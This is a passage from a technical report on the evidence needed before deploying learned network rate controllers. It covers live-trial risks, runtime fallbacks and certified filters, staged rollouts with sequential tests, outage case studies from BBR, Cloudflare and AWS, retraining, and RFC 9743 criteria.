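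The operator has to count such failures session by session instead of relying on averages. If the operator defined a failure in advance and found none in 125,000 streams, about as many as Pensieve had in the main experiment, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.4 in 100,000. This is much better evidence than an emulator usually provides, because the streams come from real connections. But at a million streams an hour, the bound still allows up to about 24 failures an hour, and it assumes that failures are independent.

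Adding sessions to a trial does not make it more likely to include an event that affects everyone at once. If a major cable breaks about once a year at an unpredictable time, a one-week trial has a 2% chance of including a break, whether it covers a thousand sessions or 30 million. An eight-month trial has about a 50% chance. Small trials also cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when most flows on a link run the new controller.

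### People who did not choose the risk

A live trial reveals failures by exposing people to them. If a controller fails in one session in 1,000, a trial of a million sessions produces about 1,000 failures, and the people affected do not benefit from the discovery at the time.

Puffer's viewers had registered for a research study, although they could not choose their controller. In a worldwide trial on a commercial site, such as Facebook's, most viewers probably did not know they were taking part. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), the university's ethics board decided that Puffer was not human subjects research, which settled which research rules applied. That decision seems reasonable for free television, where the worst likely outcome is a frozen picture, but it is a poor precedent for a network that carries emergency calls.

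Even informed consent from users would not cover everyone at risk. A new controller can take capacity from another person in the same home or from a different company's traffic on the same link. The operator has no measurements from these people, so the harm to them does not appear in the data for either the treatment group or the comparison group. Spang's designs estimate spillover only for the operator's own remaining flows, which may stand in for outside traffic if both use similar controllers.

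An operator of critical infrastructure can limit the risk by trying the controller on nightly backups or software updates, over links that carry no urgent messages. A slow backup does little harm. But long bulk transfers behave differently from short, urgent messages, and quiet links behave differently from crowded ones, so success in these trials is only weak evidence that the controller is safe for the most important traffic.

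## Limits enforced while the controller runs

A policy can pass proofs, tests and trials and still fail in conditions that nobody tried. An operator can accept this risk and limit the damage its decisions can do. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes the usual proposal for learned functions in mobile radio networks, where the control loop takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. An untrusted policy runs alongside a verified fallback, and a monitor hands control to the fallback when the network approaches the edge of a safe region. Only the fallback and the switching rule need proofs. Both are small and deterministic, so these proofs are much easier than proofs about a neural network and a network path together.

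### Narrowing what the policy decides

The weakest limits restrict the policy's choices without checking the state of the network. Orca, for example, limits each correction to a factor of four. *Canopy* documents a long stretch of low utilisation that happened entirely within this limit. A narrower range would help less than it seems, because corrections compound. If each correction could cut the window by at most 10%, ten such cuts in a row would still shrink it to 35% of its original size, ignoring whatever Cubic regained in between.

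Fixed limits on the window would prevent this drift. On the example link, a window between 80 and 150 packets would keep a single flow at 80% utilisation or more, with at most 20 milliseconds of queueing delay. But the same limits would cause long delays on a shared link. Ten flows at the 80-packet minimum would keep 700 packets in the queue, adding 280 milliseconds of delay, and none could reduce its window further.

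Oracle restricts learning further in bpftune, an open-source program that tunes Linux automatically. For congestion control, bpftune uses no neural network and learns only which of four existing algorithms to use: Cubic, BBR, H-TCP or DCTCP, the last designed for data centres. It chooses once, when a connection opens, and keeps separate scores for each remote host. When a connection closes, bpftune calculates a penalty from how far the connection's lowest round-trip time was above the lowest on record for that host and how far the algorithm's highest delivery rate was below the record. The algorithm's score then moves a quarter of the way towards the new penalty. New connections get the algorithm with the lowest score, except for one in 20, which gets an algorithm chosen at random.

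Oracle tested bpftune between two virtual networks on one machine, with artificial loss or delay.

| Condition | Throughput without bpftune | Throughput with bpftune | Algorithm chosen most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 51.5 Gbps | 48.4 Gbps | DCTCP |
| 5% loss | 0.51 Gbps | 1.17 Gbps | BBR |
| 10% loss | 0.04 Gbps | 0.33 Gbps | BBR |
| 10 milliseconds of added delay | 6.0 Gbps | 32.6 Gbps | BBR |
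| 100 milliseconds of added delay | 3.6 Gbps | 5.4 Gbps | BBR |

Every connection runs an algorithm that engineers already know, so it can do no worse than the worst of the four would do on that path. Performance can still be bad, as the 10% loss result without bpftune shows. A random choice picks something other than the algorithm with the best score three times in four, so about one connection in 27 gets an algorithm with a worse score, however long bpftune has been learning. The score also doesn't measure harm to other senders. On a path with a small buffer, bpftune could settle on BBR even though BBR crowds out Cubic there.

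### Falling back when conditions look unfamiliar

Another approach lets a policy use its full range of actions while conditions resemble its training, and switches to a fallback when they don't. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested this on Pensieve in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simple buffer-based rule like BBA as the fallback and compared three warning signals.

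Novelty detection uses only the inputs. At each step, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements and combines the latest pairs (five for recorded traces, 30 for artificial ones) into a sample. A classifier has learned the region that contains most of the training samples, and it raises an alarm if the new sample lies outside it. After three alarms in a row, the player switches to the fallback.

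The other two signals come from ensembles of five neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In the agent ensemble, each network is a complete policy, and the signal is how much the policies disagree about which bitrate to choose. In the value ensemble, each network predicts the future reward of the same policy, and the signal is how much the predictions differ. Both methods ignore the two outputs farthest from the average. They trigger the fallback when the signal's variance over the last five steps exceeds a threshold several times in a row.

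Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve separately on six sets of throughput data, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial, and tested each version on all six. When training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve always beat the fallback. In the 30 mismatched combinations it usually lost, and it sometimes did worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three signals improved the average, the median and the worst result across these 30. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while the value ensemble had the best single result. The agent ensemble did much worse, and its average was below that of random choice.

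Rotman and colleagues suspect that equally good policies sometimes choose different bitrates even in familiar conditions. They had set the thresholds so that performance in those conditions was the same with all three signals. The agent ensemble therefore had to tolerate more disagreement, and so it missed real problems. Their suspicion conflicts with the idea that good policies act alike, which Amir and colleagues used to select among copies of Aurora. The two studies used different controllers and measures of disagreement, so an operator would have to check whether disagreement is a useful warning for its own controller.

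False alarms reduce performance. In all six matched tests, the protected versions did worse than plain Pensieve, though still better than the fallback. Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces this loss, but perhaps not by much. If 5% of samples raised false alarms independently, three in a row would occur in about 3% of viewings of the 240-chunk test video. But successive samples share most of their data, so false alarms tend to cluster. If the same 5% came in runs of three, the average viewing would contain four such runs. Rotman and colleagues specify when the player leaves Pensieve but not when it may return. If the switch is permanent, a single false run leaves the player on the fallback for the rest of the video.

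Waiting also delays the response to a real problem, because Pensieve chooses at least two more chunks after the first alarm. On the 2 Mbps connection in the earlier example, two chunks in a row at 4,300 kilobits per second would freeze the picture for about seven seconds. Novelty detection also took 0.5 milliseconds of computing time per decision, and the ensembles took 3 to 4. This delay is negligible for a video player that decides every few seconds, but a congestion controller that decides every 10 milliseconds would spend 30–40% of its time on an ensemble.

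Another weakness of novelty detection is that it checks for unfamiliar conditions rather than dangerous ones. Verily found that Pensieve can choose the lowest quality when its buffer is nearly full, and this may well happen in conditions that novelty detection accepts as normal. A monitor like the one Al-Eryani describes avoids this weakness because it responds to the state of the network, such as queue length. The fallback can also have faults. Rotman and colleagues chose theirs without a proof, because it had worked well in practice. BBR has also worked well in practice, yet CC-Fuzz found a trace that stalls it permanently.

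### Correcting each action before it takes effect

The strongest design checks every action. In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) place a software filter, which they call a certified operator, between the controller and the scheduler that sends packets from a device's queues. At each time step, the controller proposes how many packets to send from each queue and how many to drop. The filter executes the permitted action closest to the proposal, so a proposal that already follows the rules passes unchanged.

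The main rule keeps each queue below a cap. If q packets are waiting, at most A can arrive during the step, and the cap is Q, the number of packets removed, s, must satisfy

q + A − s ≤ Q, or s ≥ q + A − Q.

If 800 packets are waiting, at most 300 can arrive and the cap is 1,000, the filter must remove at least 100. If the queue starts below the cap and every step follows this rule, the queue never exceeds the cap, whatever the controller proposes. The proof doesn't involve the neural network, so it avoids the difficulty that large networks create for offline proofs about the closed loop.

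A scheduler may send fewer packets than the filter requests. If it sends only 80% of its target, the target has to be 125 packets for 100 to leave. If the device can send only 60 packets in the step and may not drop any, the queue could reach 1,040, so the filter can't guarantee the cap. The filter then reports the step as infeasible, records a shortfall of 40 packets and runs its fallback.

The fallback minimises the squared distance from the controller's proposal plus the shortfall times a weight, α. An operator has to choose α carefully. If the controller proposes to send nothing and α is 100, the fallback sends only 50 packets, although it could send 60. It sends the full 60 only if α is at least 120.

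If the device may drop packets, it can send 60, drop 40 and stay within the cap. With unlimited dropping, the filter can always stay within the cap, but only by losing data. An operator that needs every message to arrive has to restrict dropping and accept that some steps will be infeasible. The operator also has to derive the cap from its delay limit. On the example link, a cap of 1,000 packets allows 400 milliseconds of queueing delay, so a limit of 100 milliseconds requires a cap of 250 packets.

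Another rule requires removals from a queue above a set threshold to exceed the largest possible arrivals by a margin. In the example, a threshold of 700 packets and a margin of 20 raise the minimum removal from 100 to 320. The filter can also reserve a minimum share of capacity for one class of traffic. In a simulation with a poor controller and no reserved share, urgent traffic had very long delays while bulk traffic did well. The reserved share may be the most useful rule for an operator of critical infrastructure, because it directly prevents the controller from starving urgent messages at that device.

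Bilal and colleagues evaluated the filter in a Python model that counts bytes, with delayed measurements and actions. They tested three controllers with and without the filter. One served queues in proportion to their length, one acted at random, and one deliberately starved a queue. The filter hardly changed the results of the first two. With the third, it greatly reduced the longest delays and restored throughput, but some steps were infeasible and so had no guarantee. None of the three controllers was a neural network.

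The check took an average of 0.04 milliseconds for 128 queues and 0.34 milliseconds for 512, within a time step of 1 millisecond. These times exclude collecting measurements, running the controller and applying the action. Bilal and colleagues did not test the filter on Linux or on network hardware, so they did not measure how closely a real scheduler follows its targets.

### What the filter has to know

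The guarantee depends on four assumptions. A switch that holds the queue can meet most of them, but an end host usually cannot.

| Assumption | Switch that sees its own queue | End host that sees only its own flow |
|---|---|---|
| No more packets arrive than the stated maximum | Enforced rate limits or the speeds of incoming links provide a maximum | Unknown, because other senders share the queue |
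| The filter has a valid upper bound on the queue | The switch can count its packets, though the count may be slightly old | The host has to infer the queue from round-trip times, which include other delays |
| The scheduler delivers at least a known share of its target | The operator can measure this on the device | The host doesn't control the scheduler at the bottleneck |
| The code that builds and solves the constraints is correct | Trusted unless someone verifies it separately | Trusted unless someone verifies it separately |

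Even on a switch, the arrival limit may be only an estimate. Where no contract or rate limit exists, Bilal and colleagues suggest setting it at a high percentile of recent arrivals, such as the 99th, plus a margin. With steps of 1 millisecond and no margin, arrivals would exceed the 99th percentile about ten times a second. The filter flags each breach only after the extra packets have arrived. The cap is therefore much more reliable for traffic with enforced rate limits than for other traffic.

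Old measurements make the filter more restrictive. Suppose the latest count of 800 packets is two steps old, and in each step since then up to 300 packets may have arrived and at least 200 departed. The queue could now hold up to 1,000 packets, so the required removal rises from 100 to 300.

Bilal and colleagues note that the filter can also run on a host. There it can protect the host's own outgoing queue, but it can't stop a learned sender such as Aurora from filling a queue elsewhere. A host can enforce a cruder limit without measuring that queue. If a private network has ten senders and each may have at most 25 packets in flight, the bottleneck never holds more than 250 packets, or 100 milliseconds of delay on the example link. But a sender alone on the link can then use only a quarter of the link's capacity. A switch can avoid this waste because it can detect whether other traffic is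 present. An operator that owns the bottleneck can therefore get a much better guarantee by putting the filter there and leaving the hosts' controllers untrusted, but on the public Internet an operator often doesn't own the bottleneck.

### Whether a tight filter removes the gains of learning

A filter strict enough to provide a guarantee may leave the controller little to decide. In the queue example, suppose the device can remove 400 packets per step. If the operator can say that at most 300 packets will arrive, the rule reserves 100 of those removals for the long queue and lets the controller assign the other 300. If the operator can only say that at most 600 will arrive, the rule reserves all 400 for the long queue.

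How much a limit reduces performance depends on how often it conflicts with good decisions. The best evidence on this for learned controllers comes from *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026). Its tool, ReGuard, searches for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written ones on the same link. On one fast link with occasional packet loss, the learned controller Sage got 94% less throughput than the hand-written BBR. ReGuard compares the controllers' decisions in such cases and derives simple rules for when to speed up or back off, based on thresholds on the current measurements. When a rule applies, it shifts Sage's action by a small fixed step. Otherwise, Sage's action is unchanged.

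Sage fell short of the best hand-written controller by an average of 63.8% in the conditions the search found, compared with 1.7% on normal traces. The first set of rules removed 80% of the 63.8% gap. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, a new search found an average gap of 3.8%. The rules also slightly improved performance on normal traces, while retraining worsened Sage's gap there by up to 15 times. Correcting a policy's weak spots therefore doesn't have to reduce its usual performance.

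However, ReGuard does not guarantee a maximum delay or a minimum throughput. Its rules come from the failures its search found, and a small fixed step may be too weak to prevent a new failure. Hè and colleagues also leave fairness among several flows to future work. Their results show that mild corrections can have little downside, but an operator considering a strict filter would need to know more.

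The objection is strongest when the policy does well because of behaviour that the filter forbids. *Canopy*, for example, has a rule against increasing the window when delay is high. A filter could enforce this rule by choosing the smaller of the old and new windows whenever it applies. Every executed action would then follow the rule, whereas training with the verifier left many steps without a complete proof. The filter has an easier task because it handles only the delays that occur, while a complete proof has to cover a range of possible delays. But the filter would also impose the rule's disadvantage against Cubic at every step.

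An operator can measure how much the filter interferes with the policy by recording how often it changes an action and by how much, as Bilal and colleagues do. If the filter changes most actions, it largely determines what the controller does, and a simple hand-written controller would probably do as well as the policy.

### Switching back and forth

Two controllers that each work well alone can fail if control passes back and forth between them. Suppose the controllers must remove two errors, one in the queue length and one in the sending rate. At each step, controller A sets the queue error to twice the current rate error and the rate error to zero. Controller B sets the rate error to twice the current queue error and the queue error to zero. Either one alone removes both errors within two steps. If they alternate at every step, a rate error of 1 becomes a queue error of 2, then a rate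 error of 4, then a queue error of 8, and the error keeps doubling. If each controller runs for at least two steps before switching, both errors fall to zero.

Real controllers are more complex, but the example shows why a proof about the fallback alone is not enough and why a minimum time between switches can help. Oracle's bpftune avoids the problem within a connection by choosing an algorithm only once. Rotman and colleagues wait for several alarms in a row, which prevents a single odd measurement from causing a switch. ReGuard's rules have no memory, so Sage's action can jump up or down by the fixed step whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. The measured results include the effect of these jumps on one flow, but not on several flows sharing a queue.

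The filter of Bilal and colleagues has less of this problem under the cap rule, because the correction grows gradually the further a proposal is outside the permitted range. The rule for long queues is more abrupt. In the example, the required removal jumps from 0 to 320 packets when the queue reaches 700, so service could alternate sharply while the queue stays near that length. The cap still holds at every certified step if the assumptions hold, because the proof allows any pattern of arrivals up to the stated maximum, including patterns caused by senders reacting to the alternation.

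Bilal and colleagues also prove that the rule for long queues keeps the average queue finite. With at most 300 arrivals and 400 removals per step, their formula gives a bound of 23,450 packets, more than 20 times the cap. That is far too loose to give a useful limit on delay. Neither proof limits how sharply the service rate varies, and sharp changes can still disturb senders that react to delay.

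A fallback also starts from whatever state the policy has left the network in. If Orca's neural network leaves 400 packets in flight on the example link and the operator switches to plain Cubic, Cubic starts with 400 and keeps increasing that number until it detects a loss. The monitor therefore has to switch early enough for the fallback to recover. If the queue can grow by 600 packets between crossing the switching threshold and the fallback first taking effect, a cap of 1,000 requires a threshold no higher than 400. A lower threshold leaves more room for recovery but causes more unnecessary switches, so the operator has to test the policy, monitor and fallback together, including the return to the policy after each alarm.

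## Staged rollout and the evidence from outages

After testing the policy, its monitor and its fallback together, an operator still has to choose how quickly to deploy them. In a staged rollout, the new controller starts with little or no control over traffic and must pass a check, called a gate, before each increase. If it fails, the operator withdraws it while few connections depend on it.

### What each gate can reveal

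| Stage | What runs | Failures it can reveal | Failures it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The policy computes actions from live measurements, but only the old controller's actions take effect | Crashes, slow decisions, missing or out-of-range inputs, strong disagreement with the old controller | Anything that depends on how the network responds to the policy |
| Small share | The new controller on 1% of senders, chosen at random | High delay, loss or low throughput on individual connections | Interaction among many copies |
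| One region | The new controller on nearly all senders in one region | Unfairness among copies, harm to the remaining traffic | Conditions that exist only in other regions |
| Everywhere | The new controller on nearly all senders, with a small group left on the old one | Faults in systems that all regions share | Events that have not happened yet |

Shadow mode is the only stage that puts no traffic at risk. Operators can also use it to measure how much of the policy's real input a proof covers. For the Aurora proofs over the middle 70% of each input range, they could use a few days of logs to check whether most real measurements fall inside that region.

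But those measurements come from a network that the old controller is running. On the example link with a 100-packet buffer, Cubic never has fewer than 140 packets in flight once it has settled, so at least 40 are always queueing. A shadow policy might respond to every such measurement by proposing a window 5% smaller, which looks like a sensible way to shorten the queue. If the policy were in control, seven of these cuts would empty the queue. Cubic never lets that happen, so the logs contain no example of what the policy would do next. It might hold the window there, or keep cutting until the link is mostly idle.

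The network can also respond differently to the new controller than to the old one. Google tuned early versions of BBR to keep queues very short, and some connections on mobile networks got stuck at low rates. Those networks allocate capacity to a phone partly according to how much data is waiting for it, so a sender that kept the queue short received less. In shadow mode behind Cubic, which keeps the queue long, BBR would have measured plenty of capacity.

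### Why 1% of flows is a test of single copies

At the second stage, the policy's actions take effect, but two flows running it almost never share a link. If ten flows share a link and each has a 1% chance of running the policy, two or more will run it on only about one link in 230. This biases A/B tests, and it means the trial can miss faults that occur only when many copies share a link.

Philip, Ware and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting TCP Congestion Control Throughput Models & Fairness Properties At Scale*, report that BBR flows share capacity well among themselves at the edge of the Internet, where few flows meet, but can become very unfair to each other at the scale of the core. Even a trial in which every flow ran BBR could have missed this unfairness if its links carried only a few flows.

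The regional stage should therefore include the operator's busiest shared links, and ideally some with small buffers. Starting in a quiet region is safer, but passing there is little evidence that the controller will be safe in a crowded one.

### A gate with numbers

A hypothetical service handles a million sessions an hour and gives the new controller to 1% of them, or 10,000 an hour. It counts a session as failed if queueing delay exceeds 100 milliseconds for more than a second. One session in 1,000 fails under the old controller, and the operator wants to withdraw the new controller if it doubles that rate.

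Checking an ordinary significance test every hour would produce many false alarms over a week, because each check is another chance for random variation to cross the limit. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score. With p₀ = 0.001 as the acceptable failure rate and p₁ = 0.002 as the unacceptable one, each session changes the score by

- ln(p₁/p₀) = +0.69 if it fails
- ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = −0.001 if it succeeds.

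If the score falls to −3, the evidence favours the acceptable rate and the score restarts at zero. If it reaches 8.1, the operator rolls back the controller. With these thresholds, a controller no worse than the old one has about a 5% chance of triggering a rollback during the week. One that doubles the failure rate triggers a rollback after about 20,000 sessions on average, or two hours, and one that fails every time triggers it after 12 sessions.

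These figures assume that sessions fail independently. A broken cable can make hundreds fail at once under either controller, so the operator should compare the two groups, but only after rolling back. The old controller's sessions also need their own limit, because the new controller may be taking capacity from them.

Ruling out a smaller deterioration takes longer. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 10% rise in the failure rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about 1.8 million sessions in each group. At 10,000 sessions an hour per group, this takes seven and a half days, including a weekend. Choosing a measure of harm to other traffic is harder. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes current methods for testing whether a new controller shares reasonably with existing ones as inconsistent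 and inefficient.

Rollback is too slow to keep a queue from overflowing. If Aurora were already sending at the example link's full capacity and returned a = +2 every 40 milliseconds, it would fill an empty 1,000-packet buffer in about 0.7 seconds. A rollback command can take up to a minute to reach every machine, about 90 times as long, so only limits enforced on the machine itself can act in time.

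A fast rollback does limit the number of people affected. At a 1% share, about 170 sessions start with the faulty controller in one minute. If the operator has deployed it everywhere and takes three hours to remove it, three million sessions start with it. Connections already open may keep the faulty policy until they close, unless the software can replace it mid-connection. An operator should therefore time the rollback in a drill that includes long connections.

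### BBR, the best-documented release

BBR is hand-written, so its history is evidence about rollouts but not about neural networks. Google started with its private backbone, where it controls the senders and the links. It began replacing Cubic there in 2015, and by 2016 all of the backbone's TCP traffic used BBR. Google's engineers noticed no regressions. The company then enabled BBR for a small, randomly chosen share of YouTube viewers.

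The YouTube stage exposed a problem that could not occur on the private backbone. Many Internet providers let a connection start fast and then drop all traffic above a much lower rate. BBR estimated the path's capacity from the initial burst and kept losing packets when it probed for more bandwidth. Google added a model of these limits to BBR.

Google's engineers expected BBR to converge towards a fair share when it shared a link with Cubic, except in very large buffers, where they knew Cubic would take more. In a test Google presented in 2016, one BBR flow and one Cubic flow shared a 10 Mbps link with a buffer 32 times the bandwidth-delay product. BBR got 40% of the bandwidth and Cubic got 60%, which looked fair.

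Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling BBR’s Interactions With Loss-Based Congestion Control*, showed why this test was misleading. APNIC's *Modelling BBR’s interactions with loss-based congestion control* (2020) summarises their finding that a BBR flow's throughput does not depend on how many loss-based flows it competes with. If one BBR flow keeps its 40% against 16 Cubic flows, it gets 4 Mbps and leaves each of them 0.375 Mbps, compared with an equal share of 0.59 Mbps. By then BBR was the default for YouTube, which carried more than 11% of Internet traffic, according to Ware and colleagues. The YouTube trial measured playback and delay for YouTube's viewers, so damage to other companies' traffic would not have appeared in its results.

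High packet loss was the other main problem. Ivanov (2020), in *Evaluating BBRv2 on the Dropbox Edge Network*, reports loss of up to 6% on Dropbox machines running BBRv1, versus about 0.5% on those running Cubic with pacing. BBRv2 added loss targets, limits on data in flight, and spare room for new flows. Ivanov found it a definite improvement over both BBRv1 and Cubic.

The third version, released in 2023, consists of bug fixes and performance tuning. Some of the bugs had kept flows from converging to the right bandwidth, and Cardwell (2023) warned in *Linux TCP BBRv3 open source release* that many conclusions about the second version would no longer apply. A year later, Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *BBRv3* that all of Google's public TCP traffic for its home page and YouTube used the new version. They listed lower loss and better coexistence with Cubic among its advantages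 over the first version, and reported YouTube throughput within 1% of the first version's. For QUIC, a newer protocol that carries part of the same traffic, Google was still comparing the two versions on a small share of users.

Independent tests support only part of this. In *Insights into BBRv3's Performance and Behavior by Experimental Evaluation*, Bless, Lihotzki and Zitterbart (2025) used real hardware at 100 Mbps to 10 Gbps and repeated each run 30 times. BBRv3 was still unfair to Cubic, and late-starting flows took a long time to reach a fair share. On a 100 Mbps path with a 50-millisecond round trip, a single BBRv3 flow caused around 50 milliseconds of queueing delay, while BBRv1's delay peaked at about 12. BBRv3's delay was still much lower than Cubic's would have been, because Cubic would have filled the whole buffer, which was eight times the bandwidth-delay product. *BBRv3 Startup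 Behavior* also found that flows that take a larger share at the start can keep it for the rest of the connection.

Whether BBR's third version is fairer than its second depends on the test. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), the third version was the fairest of the three against a single loss-based flow, but slightly less fair than the second when five BBR flows competed with five loss-based ones. Models built for earlier versions did not closely predict the third version's throughput. The paper also found that the first version dominates the third on small buffers. During an upgrade from the first to the third, the new version could therefore look bad at a 1% share only because the old one was taking bandwidth from it.

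Google could replace BBR only on its own servers. In its 2024 slides, it called the first two versions obsolete and announced a plan to upgrade the copy in standard Linux. According to IETF's *CCWG, 18 March 2025, Bangkok, Thailand* (2025), a BBR team member was still telling people in March 2025 to use the code on GitHub instead, because the two differed greatly. A supplier of a learned controller could have the same difficulty withdrawing a faulty policy after customers have installed it.

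### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. Its outage in November 2025 involved a data file for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The outage did not involve a learned rate controller. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The file lists the model's input features. Cloudflare's systems rebuilt it every five minutes from a database and sent it to every machine on the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 features, although the model normally used about 60. The software that read the file crashed, which also crashed the newer version of the program that routes customers' traffic.

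Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not contain the damage, because a single updated part could produce a bad file that went everywhere. It also made the fault harder to find, because each new file could be good or bad depending on which part ran the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack. To limit harm, an operator has to stage the change at the point where it reaches the traffic.

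Cloudflare took much longer to find the fault than to notice the errors. By its timeline, errors reached customers at 11:28, an automated test detected them at 11:31, and a correct file went out at 14:30. An operator that expects to roll back within a minute is assuming it already knows what to roll back.

The older version of the routing program kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. A gate that counted only error messages would have passed this version. A rate controller that replaces an unreadable policy with a constant action could also fail without producing error messages.

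Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains why no check stopped the file. New software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could reverse a release automatically. Configuration changes skipped these safeguards and reached 90% of servers within seconds. A second outage, on 5 December, also began with an instant configuration change and affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

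The weights of a neural policy are also a data file that changes how unchanged software behaves. An operator that regularly retrains the policy and distributes the weights automatically could repeat Cloudflare's mistake even if it stages every software release. Cloudflare has since extended gradual release and automatic reversal to configuration changes, and a machine that receives an unreadable file now keeps the previous one. The company expects the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. A neural policy needs more than a readability check, because a readable weights file can still contain a bad controller.

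### Amazon, October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 to the automation that updates DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services depend on. This outage did not involve a learned rate controller either.

A program called the Planner writes successive plans for these records, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. Before starting, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, its check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. A second Enactor then deleted the old plan as part of its normal clean-up. This removed every address for the service in the region and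 left the automation unable to repair the record.

A rollout gate would probably not have caught this fault, because it was dormant in software already in use and needed an unlucky sequence of delays to appear. But an operator distributing policies can avoid the same race by having each machine check the version at the moment of installation, so that a delayed update can't replace a newer policy with a withdrawn one.

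Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 in the morning, after two hours and 37 minutes, but new virtual machines did not launch normally again until 1:50 in the afternoon. A management system needs a lease on a physical server before it can start anything there, and it had lost its leases during the failure. It then tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that leases timed out before the work finished and had to be queued again. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Engineers had no established procedure for it and ended it by limiting incoming work and restarting machines.

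A network can get into a similar state if packets wait so long that senders give up on them and resend them. Removing the faulty controller does not clear the backlog, so a rollback plan also needs a way to reduce the load, and the operator should measure recovery until the queues are back to normal.

Automatic protection also made the outage worse for a time. Health checks on load balancers, which spread requests over servers, alternated between passing and failing because new machines did not yet have working network connections. The system removed healthy capacity, restored it and removed it again, until engineers disabled the automatic switching. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove at a time. An automatic rollback needs a similar limit, since moving a million sessions to another controller at once is a large, untested change.

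### No known outage from a learned controller

As of October 2026, no operator appears to have publicly attributed an outage to a learned rate controller. This is weak evidence of safety, because few operators are known to run such controllers and operators choose what to publish. AWS, for example, commits to publishing a report only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. A controller that slowed a few per cent of connections for an evening would fall well below that threshold, and the operator might never trace the slowdown to the controller.

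### What retraining does to the evidence

A retrained policy is a new controller, even if the architecture, reward and training data stay the same. The third version of BBR came with a short, readable list of changes, and its developers still warned that earlier findings might not apply. Retraining can change every weight without producing a list of what those changes do, and it can remove properties that a verifier had proved, as happened with Pensieve.

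| Evidence about the old weights | What the new weights need |
|---|---|
| Proofs about single decisions | A new run of the verifier, which takes hours for small policies |
| Proofs about a filter that limits any controller's actions | Nothing new, as long as the filter and its assumptions are unchanged |
| Emulated tests | A repeat of the tests, including all traces that broke earlier versions, plus a new search for bad traces |
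| Thresholds for alarms based on the policy's outputs | New calibration |
| Live trials | A new rollout from the first gate |

An operator could shorten some of this by using a verifier to find the largest difference between the old and new policies' outputs, as Amir and colleagues did for copies of Aurora. If that difference is smaller than the margin by which the old policy satisfied a property, the new policy satisfies it too. This works only for single decisions, because small differences can add up over many steps in the closed loop, so the live trial still has to start again.

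This limits how often an operator can retrain. One day in shadow mode, a week at 1%, two weeks in one region and a week of further expansion take more than four weeks in total. With monthly retraining, each version would be due for replacement at about the time it reached all users, so the service would never run for long on a policy that had passed every gate. Retraining less often may do little harm, as the experience with Fugu suggests.

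Evidence can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. A policy that passed its trials beside Cubic and the first version of BBR may later share links with the third version, which affects competing traffic differently. The small group kept on the old controller can help the operator notice such changes. If the gap between that group and the one on the learned controller starts to change although neither controller has, the network around them has probably changed, and the operator should repeat the tests.

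## What standards and laws require before deployment

An operator may have to show its evidence to a standards body, a regulator or a customer. Neither Internet standards nor the main European and American documents specifically cover learned rate controllers, so the operator has to work out how general requirements apply.

### RFC 9743

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the Internet's technical standards in documents called RFCs. Its current guidance on new congestion controllers is RFC 9743, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, 2025), which replaced a 2007 version. The table lists the RFC's main criteria, marked "required" where the RFC uses a capitalised MUST, "expected" where it uses SHOULD, and "suggested" where it gives advice without either word in capitals.

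| Subject | What to evaluate | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation | Whether the controller can starve other flows, and whether it backs off when all feedback stops | Required |
| Existing traffic | Competition with standard controllers such as Cubic, counting added delay and loss as harm | Required |
| Short flows | Their effect on long flows, and the reverse | Required |
| Simple queues | Links that drop packets only when the buffer is full | Required |
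| Route changes | The effect of a sudden change of path | Required |
| Changing minimum delay | Whether the controller still works when the delay of the empty path shifts | Expected |
| Copies of the controller | How they share a link | Suggested |
| Wireless paths | Losses and capacity changes caused by the radio link | Suggested |

Several of these criteria, such as those on route changes and existing traffic, match weaknesses that the Sussex tests found in learned controllers.

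Another criterion, for overload, is that a sender facing persistent heavy loss should either stop or slow to one packet per round trip and then wait longer and longer between packets. On the example link, one packet per round trip is 25 packets a second. If Aurora starts at 2,500 and returns a = −1 at every step, it takes 187 intervals, or about 7.5 seconds, to slow down that far. If no acknowledgements arrive, its sending ratio is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A deployed version therefore needs a hand-written rule for lost feedback, and the operator has to test that rule together with the policy.

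RFC 9743 has no separate criteria for learned algorithms. Most of its criteria concern behaviour on a network, so they apply to a neural network as well as to a formula. Its advice on independent implementations is harder to apply to a learned controller. If two teams write Cubic from its specification and get different results, they may have found an ambiguity in the text. Two teams that load the same neural weights can find errors in the surrounding software, but they can't check the policy independently. If each team trains its own weights, they are testing different controllers.

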